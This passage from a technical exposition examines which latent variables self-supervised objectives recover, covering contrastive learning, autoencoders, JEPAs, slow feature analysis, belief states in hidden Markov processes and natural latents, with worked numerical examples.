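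The first term is alignment and the second is uniformity. The twist leaves the distribution of a single representation unchanged, so matching that distribution would not be enough. Matching the joint distribution of a pair can remove the ambiguity, provided the assumed model has the right form.

Several popular methods then differ in their latent model and in how they estimate entropy. SimCLR is a contrastive method for augmented images. VICReg uses no negative pairs and penalises dimensions that are constant or correlated. BYOL and SimSiam use only positive pairs, with a predictor and a stop-gradient. Mikulasch and Zenke classify these methods and JEPAs by these two choices as follows.

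| Method | Assumed latent model | Entropy estimate |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | Uniform on a sphere, von Mises–Fisher partners | Kernel density estimate |
| VICReg | Flat, Gaussian partners | Formula for a Gaussian, from the covariance matrix |
| BYOL, SimSiam | Distribution found in the data, von Mises–Fisher partners | Conditional entropy, implicit in the predictor and stop-gradient |
| JEPAs | Gaussian around a predicted representation | Conditional entropy, as for BYOL |

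On this account, SimCLR and BYOL have different losses but both assume that partners follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution. The labels "contrastive" and "non-contrastive" describe how a method estimates entropy, whereas the identifiability proofs depend mainly on the assumed relation between partners.

Under this framework, maximising the mutual information between the two representations of a pair does not by itself explain why contrastive learning works, although this is a common explanation. Mutual information does not change when an invertible function transforms either representation, so it is the same for the planted latents and for any invertible transformation of them. Maximising it can favour retaining information about the latents, but in InfoNCE the fixed similarity measure determines which coordinates are recovered. Mikulasch and Zenke also trained encoders on natural images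 with and without an additional mutual-information term, and found no systematic difference in linear-probe accuracy. The choice of latent space and entropy estimator had a clear effect.

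## What reconstruction and prediction objectives recover in theory

The contrastive proofs rely on pairs of related observations. Plain reconstruction uses single observations, and its loss measures errors in pixels. Losing a latent that changes many pixels therefore raises the loss more than losing one that changes few, regardless of what the two latents represent.

### Reconstruction keeps the directions with the most variance

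A linear autoencoder compresses $d$ pixel values into $k$ numbers with a $k \times d$ encoder matrix $E$, then reconstructs the pixels with a $d \times k$ decoder matrix $D$. Every reconstruction $DEx$ lies in a subspace of at most $k$ dimensions. The best reconstruction within a given subspace is the orthogonal projection of $x$. If the data have mean zero, the mean squared error of this projection is the variance of the data outside the subspace. Let $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$ be the eigenvalues of the data's covariance matrix. The error is lowest when the eigenvectors with the $k$ largest eigenvalues span the subspace, and that minimum is $\lambda_{k+1} + \dots + \lambda_d$. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the same subspace.

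In a simplified ball scene, the ball stays still, the lamp tints 1,000 background pixels and the paint colours the 40 pixels of the ball. Both latents have variance 1. One unit of lamp colour changes each background pixel by 0.1, and one unit of paint colour changes each ball pixel by 0.3. The lamp then contributes a variance of $1000 \times 0.1^2 = 10$ and the paint $40 \times 0.3^2 = 3.6$. An autoencoder with a bottleneck width of one keeps the lamp and drops the paint completely. If the ball covered 120 pixels, the paint's variance would be 10.8 and the autoencoder would keep the paint. Neither outcome depends on which latent a later task needs.

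The loss doesn't fix the coordinates either. Replacing $E$ with $TE$ and $D$ with $DT^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $T$, gives the same reconstructions, so the learned coordinates can be any linear mixture of the retained latents. If the pixel patterns of two latents overlap, the leading eigenvector may be a blend of the two, and a narrow bottleneck then keeps only part of each latent.

Deep autoencoders don't follow this formula exactly. If the encoder and decoder are flexible enough and the bottleneck has as many dimensions as there are latents, the reconstruction error can reach zero, and the representation must then contain every latent. With a narrower bottleneck, the squared error still depends on how much of the picture each latent changes. Van Assel and colleagues observe that such losses lead models to learn features that explain most of the input's variance, which are often not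 the most useful ones for later tasks.

### Why a plain variational autoencoder has no guarantee

Even when an autoencoder retains every latent, it may not separate them. A plain VAE assumes one fixed latent distribution and, unlike the iVAE, has no auxiliary variable. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that, in this setting, no method can guarantee to separate two or more independent latents with density $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. Infinitely many invertible maps leave this distribution unchanged but mix the latents as thoroughly as the twist in the previous section. Every entry of such a map's Jacobian is non-zero, so changing one latent changes all the transformed ones (Locatello, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, 2021).

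A model with the original latents and a model with the transformed latents can produce identical pictures, so an encoder that separates one set of latents mixes the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that even infinite data would not help.

The VAE's training bound may still favour one of the two models. Its encoder usually outputs an independent Gaussian for each learned latent, which makes the bound looser for a model whose latents are correlated given $x$, even if both models have the same likelihood. This preference comes from the restricted encoder and is not guaranteed to favour the planted axes.

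The theorem applies to arbitrary worlds. The *Commentary* notes that the theorem does not account for structure that real data may have, so some models may separate the latents in practice. The theorem also covers only independent latents, although *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) says a similar result should hold for dependent ones.

### When joint embedding needs less help than reconstruction

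Van Assel and colleagues compare reconstruction with *joint embedding*, in which the model matches the representations of two altered copies (augmentations) of an observation. They solve both problems for linear models. In their data, $k$ directions contain the important features and the other $d-k$ contain only Gaussian noise. The augmentation adds more Gaussian noise, part of which imitates the noise already in the data. The factor $\alpha$ sets the strength of that part, so a larger $\alpha$ means that the augmentation matches the irrelevant variation more closely.

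Let $v_i$ be the variance of the data along direction $i$ and $u_i$ the variance that the augmentation adds there. With unlimited data, their closed-form solutions amount to scoring each direction and keeping the $k$ highest:

$$\text{reconstruction: } \frac{v_i}{\sqrt{v_i + u_i}}, \qquad \text{joint embedding: } \frac{v_i}{v_i + u_i}.$$

The joint-embedding score is the share of variance that two copies have in common, and it doesn't depend on how large the direction is in the original picture. The reconstruction score does, because it is the square root of $v_i$ times that share. Without augmentation, $u_i = 0$ and reconstruction ranks directions by variance, as in PCA. Joint embedding then gives every direction a score of 1, so it can't rank them.

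Suppose there is one important direction with variance 1, where the augmentation adds another 1. Its scores are 0.71 for reconstruction and 0.5 for joint embedding. Let a noise direction have variance $v$, with only the imitating part of the augmentation acting on it, so that $u = \alpha^2 v$. Reconstruction ranks the noise below the important direction when $\alpha^2 > 2v - 1$, and joint embedding does so when $\alpha^2 > 1$:

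| Variance of the noise direction | Reconstruction needs | Joint embedding needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | no matching noise | $\alpha^2 > 1$ |
| 10 | $\alpha^2 > 19$ | $\alpha^2 > 1$ |

The general theorem also gives reconstruction the weaker requirement when all the noise directions have variance below a cutoff, and joint embedding the weaker requirement when they all have variance above it. In the example, the cutoff is 1, the variance of the important direction. The theorem doesn't determine which method is better when some noise directions are below the cutoff and others are above it.

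More data can't make up for an augmentation that doesn't meet these thresholds. Van Assel and colleagues prove that a supervised linear model, by contrast, learns to ignore the noise as the sample grows, regardless of the augmentation. They recommend joint embedding when irrelevant variation is strong or when good augmentations are available, and reconstruction when that variation is weak and little is known about which augmentations to use.

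This advice assumes that important features and noise occupy separate directions, and that the researcher already knows which is which, since the scores don't distinguish them. If the augmentation strongly perturbs a latent that a later task needs, joint embedding can drop that latent even when it dominates the image.

### The transition operator and slow features

Latent prediction in a video takes its pairs from consecutive frames. Let $z$ and $z'$ be the latents of two such frames in a stationary process, meaning that both have the same distribution. Consider a JEPA without a predictor network, which pulls $h(z')$ towards $h(z)$ under a *whitening* constraint: each of the $k$ learned numbers has mean 0 and variance 1, and they are uncorrelated with each other. Expanding the square gives

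$$\mathbb E\,\lVert h(z') - h(z)\rVert^2 = 2k - 2\sum_{i=1}^k \mathbb E\big[h_i(z')\,h_i(z)\big].$$

The loss is therefore lowest when the learned numbers have the highest possible correlation from one frame to the next.

Which functions of the latents achieve this depends on the *transition operator* $T$, which maps a function $\varphi$ to its expected value at the next frame, $(T\varphi)(z) = \mathbb E[\varphi(z') \mid z]$. A function with $T\varphi = \mu\varphi$ is an eigenfunction, and its eigenvalue $\mu$ is its correlation between consecutive frames. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) derives the optimum for worlds with finitely many states in which each pair of consecutive states is equally likely in either order. The best encoder returns the $k$ non-constant eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues, and its loss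 is $2\sum_{i=1}^k (1-\mu_i)$. This encoder is unique up to rotation if $\mu_k > \mu_{k+1}$.

Suppose the paint and the lamp each have two colours, coded as $+1$ and $-1$. From one frame to the next, the lamp switches with probability 0.05 and the paint with probability 0.4. The lamp's expected next value is $0.95 z_3 - 0.05 z_3 = 0.9 z_3$, so its eigenvalue is 0.9. The paint's is 0.2, and the product of the two has eigenvalue 0.18. An encoder of width one keeps the lamp, because the loss is then 0.2, compared with 1.6 for the paint. The number of pixels each affects does not change this result, provided that the encoder can read both from the picture.

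*Slow feature analysis*, which Wiskott and Sejnowski introduced in 2002, optimizes for outputs that change as little as possible over time. Klindt and colleagues point out that its objective and constraints match whitened alignment. The slowest outputs are not necessarily the most useful, since a smear drifting slowly across the camera lens would rank above a fast-moving ball.

A variable can also be predictable without changing slowly. If the paint switched with probability 0.95, its eigenvalue would be $-0.9$. Its next colour could be predicted with 95% accuracy, but alignment without a predictor would give it a loss of 3.8, close to the maximum of 4. A linear predictor can learn to reverse the sign, and with the best linear predictor, the alternating paint and the slow lamp both have a loss of $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. Balestriero and LeCun's analysis covers only the version without a learned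 predictor.

### Why LeJEPA recovers Gaussian latents

Klindt and colleagues apply this analysis to LeJEPA in a world of $N$ independent standard normal latents. Each latent follows an *Ornstein–Uhlenbeck transition*, which shrinks it slightly and adds fresh noise:

$$z_i' = \rho\, z_i + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\eta_i .$$

The noise terms $\eta_i$ are independent standard normals, and $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1. The variance remains $\rho^2 + (1-\rho^2) = 1$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between consecutive values. The encoder also has $N$ outputs, which must follow a standard Gaussian distribution.

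The eigenfunctions in this world are the *Hermite polynomials*, which begin $\mathrm{He}_1(z) = z$, $\mathrm{He}_2(z) = z^2 - 1$ and $\mathrm{He}_3(z) = z^3 - 3z$. The quadratic case takes one line:

$$\mathbb E[z'^2 - 1 \mid z] = \rho^2 z^2 + (1-\rho^2) - 1 = \rho^2(z^2 - 1).$$

A generating function gives all the others at once. The polynomials satisfy $e^{tz - t^2/2} = \sum_k \frac{t^k}{k!}\mathrm{He}_k(z)$, and averaging over the noise gives

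$$\mathbb E\big[e^{tz' - t^2/2} \mid z\big] = e^{(\rho t)z - (\rho t)^2/2}.$$

This is the same function with $\rho t$ in place of $t$. Comparing the coefficients of $t^k$ gives $\mathbb E[\mathrm{He}_k(z') \mid z] = \rho^k\, \mathrm{He}_k(z)$. With several latents, the eigenfunctions are products of Hermite polynomials, and the degrees of the factors add. For example, $z_1 z_2$ has degree 2 and eigenvalue $\rho^2$.

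Any learned number with mean 0 and variance 1 is a sum of these eigenfunctions. Let $w_d$ be the share of its variance at degree $d$. Different eigenfunctions are uncorrelated, both within a frame and between frames, so

$$\mathbb E\big[h_i(z')\,h_i(z)\big] = w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3 + \dots \le \rho .$$

Equality requires $w_1 = 1$, which means $h_i$ is linear, so any nonlinear term raises the loss. For example, at $\rho = 0.9$, an $h_i$ with 80% of its variance in linear terms and 20% in quadratic ones has a correlation of $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.81 = 0.882$, compared with 0.9 for a linear $h_i$. The minimum loss is $2(1-\rho)N$, and an encoder reaches it only if $h(z) = Qz$ for an orthogonal matrix $Q$.

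The twist from the previous section also returns independent standard normals, but its nonlinear terms give it a higher alignment loss, so it can't be optimal. The proof requires a global optimum, unlimited data and exactly $N$ outputs, but it doesn't assume that the encoder is smooth or even invertible. With fewer than $N$ outputs, the alignment loss doesn't determine which linear functions of the latents the encoder keeps, because they all have the same eigenvalue.

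LeJEPA's guarantee stops at linear identifiability, much as the auxiliary-variable theorem leaves a linear mixture for Gaussian time series.

### Latents with other distributions or different speeds

Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse for a wider class of worlds. In these worlds, the latents are independent and stationary, and each latent's next value is a function of its present value plus independent noise. If every optimal whitened encoder in such a world is linear, the latents must be Gaussian.

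The proof uses continuous time, where noise of constant strength $K$ acts on a latent with density $p$. The transition operator has the same eigenfunctions as the differential operator $\mathcal D\varphi = \frac{1}{p}(K p\,\varphi')'$. Linear recovery requires $\varphi(z) = az + b$ to be one of them. Its derivative is the constant $a$, so the equation $\mathcal D\varphi = -\lambda\varphi$ becomes

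$$K\,(\log p)'(z) = -\lambda\left(z + \frac{b}{a}\right).$$

Integrating shows that $\log p$ is a downward parabola, and the only density with this property is a Gaussian.

For other distributions, the slowest eigenfunction of a latent is still monotonic, but it is curved. For example, if a latent is uniform on $[-1, 1]$ and reflects at the ends, its slowest eigenfunction is $\sin(\pi z/2)$, which flattens near the ends. A linear regression on this eigenfunction recovers the latent with an $R^2$ of 0.986, so the theorem rules out exact linear recovery, but the error is small. LeJEPA's full Gaussian constraint also rules out exact linear recovery, because an invertible linear map of non-Gaussian latents can't have a Gaussian output.

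Gaussian latents alone do not guarantee linear recovery, because their transition may not have the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck form. For example, a rule that reverses the sign of $z$ whenever $|z| \le 1$ preserves the normal distribution but has different eigenfunctions. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck form is a modelling choice in discrete time. This form is the only possibility for a continuous diffusion with constant noise and a Gaussian distribution.

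Different speeds can cause a more serious failure, in which the encoder drops a latent. Suppose a slow latent $z_1$ has $\rho = 0.95$ and a fast latent has $\rho = 0.85$. The quadratic function $z_1^2 - 1$ has eigenvalue $0.95^2 \approx 0.90$, which is higher than the fast latent's 0.85. A whitened encoder with two outputs therefore returns the slow latent and its quadratic function, and drops the fast latent. To avoid this, the fastest latent must change less than twice as fast as the slowest. Klindt and colleagues report that encoders trained with unequal speeds made this substitution. A full Gaussian constraint rules out this pair of outputs, but the theorem doesn't cover unequal speeds.

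### How close an imperfect encoder comes

Real training reaches neither constraint exactly. Let $\delta$ be the amount by which the alignment loss exceeds that of a linear encoder with the same total variance, and let $\varepsilon$ measure how far the covariance of the representation is from the identity. For the Gaussian world with equal speeds, Klindt and colleagues prove that some orthogonal $Q$ satisfies

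$$\mathbb E\,\lVert h(z) - Qz\rVert^2 \le D + (\varepsilon + D)^2, \qquad D = \frac{\delta}{2\rho(1-\rho)}.$$

The denominator comes from the Hermite expansion. Moving one unit of variance from linear to quadratic terms lowers the correlation by $\rho - \rho^2$ and raises the loss by twice that amount. Moving it to higher-degree terms raises the loss even more, so with an excess loss of $\delta$, the nonlinear terms can hold at most $D$ units of variance. The squared term bounds the distortion of the linear part.

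At $\rho = 0.9$, an excess of $\delta = 0.018$ gives $D = 0.1$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the total error over all latents is at most about 0.12. The same excess at $\rho = 0.99$ gives $D \approx 0.91$, and the bound rises to about 1.8. When consecutive frames are nearly identical, even a strongly curved encoder has a low alignment loss, so the loss must be much closer to its minimum to guarantee the same error bound.

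### Counterexamples for Gaussian-regularised JEPAs

In the Gaussian world, the same linear encoder satisfies the Gaussian constraint and minimises the alignment loss, but in other worlds the two can conflict. Balestriero and LeCun study worlds in which each observation depends on a scene and on *nuisance*, such as the wording of a caption or the viewpoint of a photograph. They call a pair a *good view* if its two members show related scenes with independently drawn nuisance. They prove that a whitened JEPA trained on good views returns a function of the scene alone if the scene has enough directions that persist across the pair. They assume without proof that the optimum under LeJEPA's full Gaussian constraint is unique up to rotation.

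*Good Views Are Not Enough* (Xu, 2026) shows that this assumption fails for some objectives that add a Gaussian penalty to the prediction loss. The smallest example has two scenes, each with two equally likely variants. Within a pair, the scenes are correlated and the variants are independent. An encoder that ignores the variants outputs at most two values, which fit a Gaussian poorly.

Giving the two variants of each scene different outputs improves the fit. Xu's comparison encoder returns 0.1 or 1.3 for the variants of one scene and $-0.1$ or $-1.3$ for those of the other. Its total loss is below 0.369, whereas every encoder that ignores the variants has a loss above 0.417. All optimal encoders therefore keep some nuisance information. If an optimal encoder separates a scene's two variants, swapping their outputs gives another optimum that is not a sign-flipped copy of the first. A sign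 flip is the only rotation or reflection in one dimension, so the optimal encoder is also not unique up to rotation or reflection.

A second example requires exact whitening and has 512 outputs. There are 513 scenes, two of which account for half of all observations, and the nuisance is a string of 512 random signs. The scenes alone could fill all 512 outputs, but an encoder that returns only the scene still has a higher total loss (2.176, all from the Gaussian penalty) than one that returns only the nuisance (1.271). The nuisance encoder has a prediction loss of 1.25, but its outputs are much closer to Gaussian, which more than makes up for it.

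Xu proves that every optimum in this second world keeps some nuisance. The proof guarantees only slightly more than 0.015% of the variance, but the true optimum may keep much more. The results also depend on the penalty's weight and on the batch size, because the penalty grows with the number of samples in a batch. The examples show that the Gaussian constraint can change which latents a model retains when the scene alone can't produce a Gaussian output. They don't contradict Klindt and colleagues, whose latents are continuous and Gaussian.

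### Using pixel footprints to separate the latents

LeJEPA guarantees recovery of the latents only up to an unknown rotation, which can't be determined from the distribution of Gaussian latents. Zheng and colleagues instead look at how the observations depend on the latents. Their method, DSReg, takes a representation $h(z) = Qz$ and searches for a further rotation $R$ that makes each coordinate of $Rh(z)$ affect as few pixels as possible.

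They define the *footprint* of a latent as the set of observed variables that it can change. Their theorem requires *Structural Diversity*, meaning that no two latents have the same footprint. It also assumes that the effects of different latents on a pixel don't cancel in a fixed linear combination. Under these conditions, every rotation that minimises the total number of dependencies gives permutation identifiability.

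In the ball scene, suppose the picture has 1,000 pixels and the ball can cover 200 of them as it moves. The lamp affects all 1,000 pixels and the paint affects 200, for a total of 1,200 dependencies. If a 45-degree rotation blends the two, both learned numbers affect all 1,000 pixels and the total rises to 2,000. DSReg would therefore separate them, even though the lamp affects every pixel that the paint affects. Earlier conditions of this kind excluded such cases.

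The theorem can't separate position from paint. Both affect exactly the pixels that the ball can cover, so blending them adds no dependencies.

DSReg uses the observations but has no decoder. Around selected data points, it fits small linear regressions from the representation to the pixels, then chooses the rotation that makes their coefficients sparsest. In practice it minimises the sum of absolute coefficients, because this is easier to optimise than the number of nonzero coefficients. Zheng and colleagues note that this can in principle select a different rotation. DSReg can't restore a latent that the encoder has dropped, because a rotation adds no information.

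### What next-step prediction must keep

In next-step prediction of observations, a model predicts the next observation $x_{t+1}$ from a representation $r$ of the frames or tokens so far, $c$. With log loss, the best possible decoder has an expected loss of $H(x_{t+1} \mid r)$, the uncertainty about the next observation that remains once $r$ is known. This loss is at least $H(x_{t+1} \mid c)$, with equality exactly when $r$ determines the distribution $p(x_{t+1} \mid c)$.

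An optimal representation must therefore distinguish any two contexts that lead to different predictions, but it may merge contexts that lead to the same one. If the lamp takes a new random colour in every frame, its current colour doesn't help predict the next frame. A next-frame predictor may drop the colour, even if the lamp dominates the picture and reconstruction would keep it. The prediction loss doesn't penalise keeping the colour either, so whether the model keeps it depends on the architecture, the bottleneck and training.

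With squared error, whether a model recovers a latent again depends partly on how much pixel variance the latent produces. Suppose $x_t = \sum_i z_{i,t}\, w_i$, where the latents are independent with variance 1 and the pixel patterns $w_i$ don't overlap. If a latent has correlation $\rho_i$ between frames, its best linear prediction is $\rho_i z_{i,t}$, and keeping it lowers the error by $\rho_i^2 \lVert w_i\rVert^2$. A linear model with a narrow bottleneck therefore keeps the latents whose predictable part accounts for the most pixel variance.

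Balestriero and LeCun describe next-token prediction as a kind of JEPA whose pairs are the beginning of a text and its continuation. Both parts come from the same document, so they share its wording and style. Encoding wording and style can therefore help the model predict the continuation, even if they carry no information about the scene. Whether this is a fault depends on the task.

Xu tests this on a small world with a scene $S$ and a nuisance variable $U$, both equal to $+1$ or $-1$. The next token is 1 with probability $\operatorname{sigmoid}(S + 2U)$, so $U$ is more useful than $S$ for predicting the token. A whitened JEPA represented the scene almost perfectly, but a linear classifier on its slightly noisy output had a test loss of 0.674 nats per token. The same classifier on the next-token model's representation had a loss of 0.387, almost the lowest achievable. When Xu removed the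 effect of $U$ on the token, the JEPA had a slight advantage, but this check used only one trained encoder.

Without further assumptions, next-step prediction does not determine the coordinates of $r$. A flexible decoder can undo any invertible transformation of $r$, so every transformed version achieves the same loss.

### Belief states in a hidden Markov process

Many processes have a hidden state that the observations reveal only in part. In a *hidden Markov process*, the state $s_t$ moves from $i$ to $j$ with probability $A_{ij}$, and state $j$ produces the observation $x$ with probability $B_j(x)$. An optimal predictor can't use $s_t$ directly, because it receives only the observations. What it can compute is the *belief state*, the probability of each hidden state given everything observed so far:

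$$b_t(i) = P(s_t = i \mid x_1, \dots, x_t).$$

The next-observation distribution follows by summing over the present and next states:

$$p(x_{t+1} = x \mid x_1, \dots, x_t) = \sum_j B_j(x) \sum_i b_t(i)\, A_{ij} .$$

After observing $x$, Bayes' rule updates the belief:

$$b_{t+1}(j) = \frac{B_j(x) \sum_i b_t(i)\,A_{ij}}{\sum_{l} B_l(x) \sum_i b_t(i)\,A_{il}} .$$

The new belief depends only on the old belief and the new observation. A model that tracks $b_t$ can therefore discard past observations without making its predictions worse.

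Suppose a lamp is either red or blue and switches with probability 0.1 per step. A faulty sensor reports the correct colour 80% of the time, and the initial belief is 50% for each colour. After one report of red, the belief in red is 0.8. Before the next report, it falls to $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$, so the probability of another report of red is $0.74 \times 0.8 + 0.26 \times 0.2 = 0.644$. If the sensor reports red again, the belief rises to $0.592/0.644 \approx 0.92$. If it reports blue, the belief in red falls to about 0.42.

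The lamp has only two states, but the belief can take many values. An optimal predictor has to distinguish these values because they lead to different predictions. After two reports of red, its best guess about the lamp's colour is still wrong 8% of the time, so a linear probe for the planted state would score below 100% even on a perfect model. A researcher testing whether the model has learned the process should also compare its representation with the belief.

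A single prediction may require less information than the full belief contains. With three hidden states and two possible observations, the belief has two free numbers, but the next-observation distribution has only one. A recurrent model must also carry forward what it needs for later predictions, so its state must determine the probabilities of all future sequences. A transformer can attend to earlier tokens, so its representation of the latest token doesn't have to contain all this information. The argument also doesn't imply that a model represents the belief linearly, which has to be tested experimentally.

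If every observation reveals the hidden state exactly, the belief assigns that state probability 1, so tracking the belief is the same as tracking the state. This happens when the mixing function is injective and the future depends only on the present latents. But two hidden states may have the same observation probabilities and the same transitions. Future observations then don't depend on which of the two the process is in, so an optimal predictor may merge them, and next-step prediction doesn't guarantee recovering a planted latent that differs between them.

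## Natural latents and the claim that the objective should not matter

In the proofs so far, the loss and the choice of pairs determine which latents a model recovers. The natural abstraction hypothesis starts from the world instead. If the world has its own preferred summaries, learners with different losses should find the same ones. John Wentworth (2021), an AI alignment researcher, set out the hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* and divided it into three claims:

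- **Abstractability:** for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds all the information that matters far away. A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but the rest of the gearbox responds only to its angle of rotation.
- **Human-compatibility:** these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- **Convergence:** a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn approximately the same summaries.

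The convergence claim bears on training objectives because two copies of a network trained with different losses are two learners in one world. A strong version of the claim predicts that they will learn the same latents. A weaker version predicts only that each will learn latents from a shared set. Under that version, one network could learn the lamp colour and the other the ball's position, as long as neither relied on some third variable that no other learner uses.

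Wentworth considered the hypothesis as a whole to be empirical, but called convergence "a more mathematical claim" that theorems should ideally settle. He was not yet sure what form the theorems should take, but he wanted them to show which systems learn which abstractions in which environments, a goal that leaves room for the objective to matter. He also proposed what amounts to an experiment with planted latents, training a predictor or agent in a simulated environment with known abstractions and then looking for those abstractions inside the model.

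### Mediation and redundancy

Two models can make identical predictions with completely different internal variables. Wentworth and Lorell later proved theorems on the narrower question of when the owner of one model can be sure that its variables are functions of the other model's variables.

Their answer requires splitting the observations into at least two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Suppose these are two frames from the same clip of the ball scene. The lamp is equally likely to be red or blue and keeps its colour throughout the clip. The ball's side is random in each frame, with the left and right halves of its track equally likely. The paint never changes.

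A variable $\Lambda$ *mediates* between the frames if they are independent once $\Lambda$ is fixed:

$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid \lambda) = P(x_1 \mid \lambda)\,P(x_2 \mid \lambda).$$

The lamp colour mediates because the two positions are independent. But the whole first frame also mediates, since fixing it leaves nothing in $X_1$ that could vary with $X_2$, and the pair of frames mediates for the same reason.

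A variable $\Lambda'$ is *redundant* if each frame alone determines it, so that $\Lambda' = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$. The lamp colour is also redundant. The ball's position in the first frame is not, because the second frame carries no information about it.

A natural latent is a variable that meets both conditions, as the lamp colour does here. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at thermal equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and the detailed states of distant chunks are independent given the temperature.

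Many worlds have no exact natural latent, because $f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ must always hold and the two parts must be independent given the value on which they agree. Real cases usually meet these conditions only approximately. *Redundancy error* is the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that remains after observing one part, measured in bits by the conditional entropy $H(\Lambda' \mid X_j)$. *Mediation error* is the information that the parts still share given $\Lambda$, $I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.

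The distance between the parts affects both errors. Suppose the lamp switches colour with probability 0.001 per frame. After ten frames, the lamp's colour differs about 1% of the time, so its redundancy error is about 0.08 bits. If the paint switches colour with probability 0.4 per frame, its colour after ten frames is almost independent of its colour now. The lamp colour alone is then close to a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell describe this as timescale separation in a Markov chain, where one component of the state persists over some interval while the rest mixes thoroughly.

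### Why a mediator determines every redundant variable

The first theorem is that any mediator $\Lambda$ determines any redundant variable $\Lambda'$. The exact case has a short proof. Given a value of $\Lambda$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. But both equal $\Lambda'$, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant. So each value of $\Lambda$ comes with just one value of $\Lambda'$.

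The approximate version follows from the usual rules for entropy. The uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ given the mediator splits into two terms:

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) = I(\Lambda'; X_1 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda, X_1).$$

The second term is at most $H(\Lambda' \mid X_1)$. For the first term, adding $X_2$ can only increase the information about $X_1$, so

$$I(\Lambda'; X_1 \mid \Lambda) \le I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) + I(\Lambda'; X_1 \mid \Lambda, X_2) \le \varepsilon_{\text{med}} + H(\Lambda' \mid X_2).$$

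Together these give

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \varepsilon_{\text{med}} + H(\Lambda' \mid X_1) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_2) \le \varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\varepsilon_{\text{red}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ is the larger of the two redundancy errors. Wentworth and Lorell prove the same bound with diagrams.

Every mediator determines every redundant variable. A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant, so it is the smallest mediator (every other mediator determines it) and the largest redundant variable (it determines every other one). If a world has two natural latents over the same parts, each determines the other, so they differ only by an invertible relabelling.

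The second theorem gives the condition for translation. Alice and Bob agree on the distribution of $X_1$ and $X_2$, and each has a latent that mediates between the two variables. Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever mediator he uses, if and only if hers is natural. The "only if" half of the proof uses the fact that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are themselves trivial mediators. Bob's latent could be either one, so Alice's must be a function of $X_1$ alone and also of $X_2$ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

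### Two batches of coin flips

In Wentworth and Lorell's numerical example, Carol has a coin whose probability of heads is unknown, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often. She then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The batches are $X_1$ and $X_2$, the coin's bias is $\Lambda$, and the median of the first batch is $\Lambda'$.

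Given the bias, the batches are independent, so the mediation error is zero. The first batch determines its own median exactly, and the second batch nearly determines the first batch's median because the two medians usually agree unless the coin is close to fair. Summing over all $1001^2$ possible pairs of counts gives a redundancy error of 0.058 bits.

A rough estimate gives a similar figure. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03. The median is therefore uncertain only when the bias lies within 0.03 of one half, which has a prior probability of about 0.06. In that range, the uncertainty is roughly one bit.

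The general bound is then $0 + 2 \times 0.058 \approx 0.12$ bits, so knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median, compared with about one bit before any flips. For a variable with two values, the best guess is wrong with a probability of at most half the remaining entropy in bits, which is 6% here. Wentworth and Lorell leave a sharper bound as an exercise. It follows from the derivation above, because $H(\Lambda' \mid X_1) = 0$ and only one redundancy error remains. This lowers the bound to 0.058 bits and the error rate to at most 3%.

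The same bound applies to any other mediator, including a neural network's representation if it mediates between the batches. Treating all 2,000 flips as separate parts would be much less useful, because a single flip gives little information about the majority. For a die with unknown bias, Wentworth and Lorell similarly recommend grouping the rolls into two halves, because their error bound grows with the number of parts.

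### Which training objectives guarantee mediation

The derivation below uses Wentworth and Lorell's definitions and the losses introduced earlier. It is not a result from their paper, which does not apply its theorems to particular losses.

A trained encoder's representation $r$ is a function of the data, so it has a joint distribution with $X_1$ and $X_2$ in the real world. The first theorem therefore applies whenever $r$ mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$ in that distribution. For a generative model with its own latents, the theorem also requires the model's distribution of observations to match the world's.

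**Lossless autoencoders.** If the decoder can rebuild the observation perfectly, $r$ determines the observation. Nothing in $X_1$ can vary once $r$ is fixed, so $r$ is again the trivial mediator. It contains the natural latent because it contains everything in the observation, so finding the natural latent there doesn't show that the network has singled it out.

**InfoNCE.** Let $s(x_1, x_2) = f(x_1)^\top f(x_2)/\tau$ be the similarity score. The encoder and the score imply a distribution of partners,

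$$q(x_2 \mid x_1) = \frac{p(x_2)\,e^{s(x_1,x_2)}}{\mathbb E_{x^-}\big[e^{s(x_1,x^-)}\big]} .$$

With many negatives, the loss minus $\log M$ tends to

$$-I(X_1; X_2) + \mathbb E\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_2 \mid x_1)\,\Vert\, q(x_2 \mid x_1)\big).$$

If training reaches the lowest possible loss, $-I(X_1;X_2)$, then $q = p$ and the score determines the density ratio $p(x_2 \mid x_1)/p(x_2)$ up to a normaliser. The model's $q$ depends on $x_1$ only through $f(x_1)$, so the true distribution $p(x_2 \mid x_1)$ does too. This means that $f(X_1)$ mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$.

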